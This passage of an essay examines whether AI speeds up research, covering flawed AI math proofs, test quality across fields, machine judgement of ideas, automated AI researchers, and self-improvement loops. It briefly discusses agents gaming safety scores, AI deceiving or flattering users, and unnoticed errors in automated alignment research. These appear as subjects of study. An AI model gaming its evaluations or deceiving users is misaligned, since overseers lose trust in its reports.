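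Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Fakti.bg, the company also revised 14 others and said it had found the problems in an internal audit. None of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). This is only weak evidence that Lean works, because 58% of the results were unchecked, so a single error would more likely than not fall among them by chance.

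Some of the corrected papers had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in the same article, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Checking is slow partly because many of the papers are hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

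If an expert needed a month to check one manuscript carefully, checking all 722 would take 60 years of expert work. Lean saves most of that time where it applies, but somebody still has to confirm that the code proves the intended result. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the formal statements in the release.

The same difficulty had already come up with OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had published a paper and a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the two did not match. In places the Lean version makes stronger assumptions than the paper, so checking the code does not guarantee that the written argument is right. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s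 approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

A proof can also be correct but prove something easier than what people wanted proved. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia and a frequent critic of hype in physics, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. The committee views the result more favourably. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept every line of it.

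Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used existing ideas without properly citing them. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his area of number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

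People had long agreed that the most famous problems were important, so when a manuscript claimed a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a question about how the prime numbers are distributed, number theorists knew at once that it mattered. But several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI could have thought of some of the more obscure questions, and suspect that the model generated them itself. Somebody now has to decide whether the answers to those questions are worth learning.

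Practical importance is even harder to judge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a few days after the release that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he has no doubt that uses would follow if people understood the new ideas (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). AI systems spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, and one manuscript gives a method of multiplying large matrices that needs far fewer steps in theory. But thezvi notes that nobody has found a case where it is faster in practice. Theoretical methods of this kind often save time only on matrices far larger than anybody will ever use.

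Other mathematicians have already begun to use some results. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had helped him avoid some technical difficulties. He was not sure anyone understood the proof, and experts had not finished checking it. He could use the result within two months because mathematicians need only a theorem's statement to build on it. If the proof turns out to be wrong, he will have to fix any work that relies on it.

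Many mathematicians want to understand a result, not just know that it is true. In September, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. For them, a correct proof that nobody can follow does not yet give them most of what they wanted from the problem.

### Comparing the fields

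| Field | Increase in options | What filtered them | What reached use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Perhaps 800 times as many molecules per chemist | Cheap screens that predicted poorly, then years of clinical trials | Approvals per research dollar kept halving about every nine years until 2010 | Decades |
| Materials | About nine times as many stable crystals on record | Reliable calculations of stability, then slow synthesis and measurement | No widely reported product by the end of 2025 | Two years |
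| Software | Up to 2.8 times as many saved changes | Automated tests, AI review and some human review | 30% more releases, with no matching rise in downloads | Months |
| Mathematics | 372 claimed results from about 4,000 problems | Lean for a third to a half, expert readers for the rest | Early use by other mathematicians, but no known practical use | Two months |

The number of options is a poor guide to the outcome in these fields. Drugs had by far the largest increase in options and the worst result, while a much smaller increase in software led to 30% more releases. The quality of the tests is a better guide. In software and mathematics, where a computer can do much of the checking, new work reached other people within months.

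Besides being cheap, tests have to predict real results and cover what people care about. High-throughput screening was very cheap but predicted too little about how drugs would work in patients. A valid proof may be of a theorem that nobody needs, and a program can pass every test without anyone wanting to download it.

Four fields can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. There are 24 ways to rank four fields, so a perfect match between good tests and good outcomes would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Even that figure is too low, because anyone who ranks the tests already knows the outcomes. The fields also had very different amounts of time, and "use" means something different in each. Options became cheap to produce in all four, so there is no field where they stayed expensive for comparison. None of the studies measured whether the timescale was compressed. More releases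 per developer could mean that each program arrives sooner or only that more arrive at once.

Comparisons within one field avoid some of these problems. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, whereas a vaccine usually takes around ten years. The trial was also fast, because the virus was spreading so widely. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and recorded the 196 infections used in its main analysis in about four months. At a tenth of the infection rate, the same trial would have taken more than three years.

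The vaccine was also unusual because scientists had worked on its technology for decades and governments paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Still, despite its quick design, the vaccine would not have been in use within a year if the trial had lasted three years.

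## Whether machines can also judge which options to pursue

Untested options pile up when producing them costs less than judging them, and this has already begun to happen with research papers. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that one system wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid expert reviewers $50 a review. Each paper got four or five reviews, which took about 52 minutes each on average. At those rates, four reviews of a $15 paper would cost $200, and reviewing the second system's papers as fast as it produced them would take six or seven people working full-time.

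If machines could review as well as those experts, they could clear the pile as fast as it grew, and the objection that speed does not show which options are worth pursuing would be much weaker. For the hypothetical 20-year technology, inventing 100 times faster saved about four years, and perfect foresight about which option would pass its tests saved about seven more. Nobody expects perfect foresight, so people mostly disagree about how good machine judgement can get, and in which fields.

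### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas for products that would cost college students less than $50. Some ideas came from people on a product design course and the rest from GPT-4, released in 2023. The AI ideas were seven times as likely as the human ideas to rank in the top tenth, based on how likely potential customers said they were to buy each product. Having AI rewrite the human ideas made no meaningful difference to their scores, so the AI ideas' advantage did not come from more persuasive wording.

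This is good evidence that AI can produce attractive ideas, but not much evidence about whether it can select the best ones. If AI supplied half of the pool, a sevenfold advantage would put 17.5% of its ideas in the top tenth, compared with 2.5% of the human ones. Someone would still have to pick those out from the other 82.5%, and in this study the customers did that. The paper's eight studies test how to produce good and varied ideas, not whether a model can identify the best before customers see them. Purchase intent is also only an early measure, because people can say they would buy a product without having to pay for it.

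Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers out of ten on much the same scales that other experts had used for the ideas alone.

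| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas led on every measure before they were carried out but trailed on all of them afterwards. With only 43 projects, their final deficit could be due to chance, but their much larger fall in scores is statistically significant. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work. Once reviewers had results, they noticed weak comparisons, high computing costs and methods that barely improved on simpler ones. Some AI proposals had also impressed reviewers by promising large studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Excluding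 the six affected ideas did not change the conclusion.

This experiment is at least as much evidence against human judgement as against machine creativity, though people tend to cite it for the latter. The reviewers who preferred the AI ideas were experts in the field. Si and colleagues found that scores before and after execution correlated only weakly in most cases, and that the correlation for the excitement of AI ideas was moderately negative. This correlation is close to the predictive validity in the selection formula. A machine would not have to judge very well to do better than these reviewers, at least for ideas like these, which were all about prompting language models.

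One person's rating of one idea is not very stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was about 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two occasions. A single rating's correlation with the rater's settled opinion can be at most the square root of the reliability, or about 0.77 here. So if a scientist's settled opinion had a predictive validity of 0.5, the predictive validity of a single rating would be only about 0.38.

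Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for a gain of 0.44 points out of ten by the unchanged idea. I would not put much weight on the disappearance, because the 0.44-point gain was within the range of chance and nearly half of the ideas were the same in both rounds, which left the evaluator little room to improve. Still, a model trained to imitate ratings also reproduces their errors.

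### Predicting a result before the experiment

The results of trying an idea are better training data than people's ratings of it. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the recorded results of past research so that the models can rank new ideas cheaply. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on how products did after launch, because a model trained on a company's past screening decisions also learns the screening panel's biases.

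In a 2025 paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether language models could tell which of two AI research ideas with the same goal had done better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, a model trained on past results and able to search the literature was right about 64% of the time, compared with about 49% for human experts. On a larger set of ideas, the model was right 77% of the time. Leading models without the special training did no better than chance.

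These percentages translate into predictive validity. If scores and true values follow normal distributions, the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

so 64% corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.43 and 77% to about 0.75. Earlier, choosing the best-scoring of 100 options at $\rho = 0.3$ gave a 10% chance of passing a demanding test that only 2% of options pass. At 0.43 the chance is about 16%, and at 0.75 it is about 45%. That would be a large gain from judgement alone, with no extra tests.

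The same method will be harder to use in fields where tests are slow, which is where it would help most. Wen and colleagues had thousands of past comparisons to learn from, because an AI experiment often takes only days and researchers publish the scores. American regulators approve only about 50 new drugs a year, so a model that predicts which drugs will succeed would have far fewer results to learn from, even with the failures included. Machine judgement is therefore likely to improve first in fields where tests are already quick.

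### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI research is the best place to look for machine judgement, because its experiments run on computers and the companies that build AI models have a strong incentive to use them for this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gave AI agents the task of reducing ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several public safety tests without making the model less capable.

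The agents' best methods substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour. The gains carried over to a test the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had not just learned to game the scores. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, each given up to eight hours and a single attempt, devised methods that did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

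The contest was uneven because the best of many attempts will usually beat a single one. If the agents' methods were no better than people's on average, the best of 20 independent attempts would beat a typical human method by nearly 1.9 standard deviations. But faster invention would have the same advantage in practice wherever tests require few resources and are fairly reliable.

### Automated researchers with an open question

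*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions without a score to optimize. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, and each paper's authors supplied a central question. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike the kind it was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of graphics chips to answer each question. Those authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

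The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. Both papers still failed badly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but the agents then chose poorly what to do next. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never went back, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

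The agents also made poor use of good criticism. Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The reviews raised many of the faults that human experts later found fatal, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not change the direction of their research.

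Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train AI to do better research, and progress might then be quick. This experiment can't show whether AI reviewers have that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that a machine had written the papers. Some of the core team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one of the tests with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures, though this time the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. They have not yet tested the strongest models. More careful reasoning had already improved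 the results between the pilot runs and the main ones, so these failures may not last.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The AI companies' own reports are more favourable. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page safety report does not mention this.

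If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, machines would have to take over at least half of the work or speed up the rest. It is therefore not surprising that Anthropic has not claimed that AI has produced a sustained doubling of its pace.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether such gains could make the acceleration self-sustaining. As in Yudkowsky's account of a self-improving machine, this requires each gain to bring another at least as large. Their rough calculation suggests that the effect is not yet that strong, though it appears to be getting stronger.

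Forethought reached a more dramatic conclusion in 2025. It argued that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so a loop of AI improving AI could accelerate even without more chips. Both Forethought and Cunningham and colleagues could be right, because Forethought's argument concerns systems that can do the entire job, from formulating research questions to training the next model, while Cunningham and colleagues describe today's systems. Getting from today's systems to the ones Forethought describes would require the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

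### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland tried to estimate what a company full of excellent researchers who think 50 times faster than people would achieve. Nobody can observe such a company yet, so they first imagined one much slower than today's. The slow company, the fast company and a present-day company all use the same total amount of computing power.

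| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As in a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | Everybody as good as the best |

AutomatedCorp's staff are fast machines, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that if losing that much thought slows progress tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by at least about ten times, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would do little better than NormalCorp has to explain why losing thought would matter so much more than gaining it.

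The comparison accounts for diminishing returns to extra staff. SlowCorp loses four-fifths of its staff while AutomatedCorp's staff grows 50-fold, and Greenblatt treats each change as worth a factor of about three. He also assumes that the machines' ideas are as varied as those of a human team, and that AutomatedCorp gets no benefit from being able to wait 50 years for a training run.

One way to explain the difference is that companies already balance researchers against computing power. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where losing nearly all the water ruins the crop but a hundred times more water hardly helps. The equal-weight formula for thought and experiments shows how much this could matter. Keep the experiments the same and change the amount of thought by a factor of 50 in each direction:

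| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown with a fiftieth of the thought | Speed-up with 50 times the thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 7.1 times | 7.1 times |
| 2 | 3.1 times | 16.3 times |

The symmetry argument holds exactly only when the elasticity is 1. At 0.5, SlowCorp would be far less productive than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be only twice as productive, and these results are consistent. Since estimates of the elasticity in AI laboratories range from about zero to well above 1, the thought experiment can't settle the matter by itself.

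Greenblatt doubts that the balance between the two inputs matters much, because AI researchers' computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless. A sceptic can answer that the largest experiments grew too, so the number researchers could run at full size may hardly have changed. SlowCorp might also be slow for reasons that don't imply a matching gain from having more time. A week is barely long enough to start a project, and Greenblatt accepts that going from a year to a week probably hurts more than going from a year to 50 years helps.

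His best reply imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are all mediocre. To them, an ordinary human company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they could use the same objections to argue that it would achieve little more than they do. Without a specific reason to think that returns to thought run out at the human level, people should not be confident that they do. This is a good argument against dismissing large speed-ups, but it gives much less support to any particular number, such as 20.

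The thought experiment also assumes that machines have good judgement, because everybody at AutomatedCorp is as good as the best human researcher. Speed alone would not produce that judgement. The agent that stopped exploring after five hours would have stopped after six minutes if it had run 50 times faster.

### What will work and what matters

Machines are currently better at judging what will work when a test for it exists. Kong and colleagues likewise find that AI is strongest on tasks with a clear structure and an outside check, and much weaker on novelty and scientific judgement.

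The ability to judge which results matter is harder to measure, even in people. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A machine trained to predict acceptance would learn from decisions that were partly luck. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

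Without a good test, it is also hard to tell whether a machine's judgement has improved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers plans to have AI systems work out how to make their successors safe. It warns that this research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor machines notice.

The scientists in Zhang and colleagues' study scored the same idea differently on different days, but the importance they attached to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed much the same. A machine could learn those priorities and apply them more consistently than the scientists do. It would then be judging ideas by those scientists' priorities, which other people might not share.

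The importance of a result can take a long time to become clear. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that a chemical change to messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, stopped it from provoking a strong immune reaction. Few people paid attention to the paper. Fifteen years later, Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine depended on that kind of change. A model trained in 2010 on how scientists had received the paper would have rated it unimportant.
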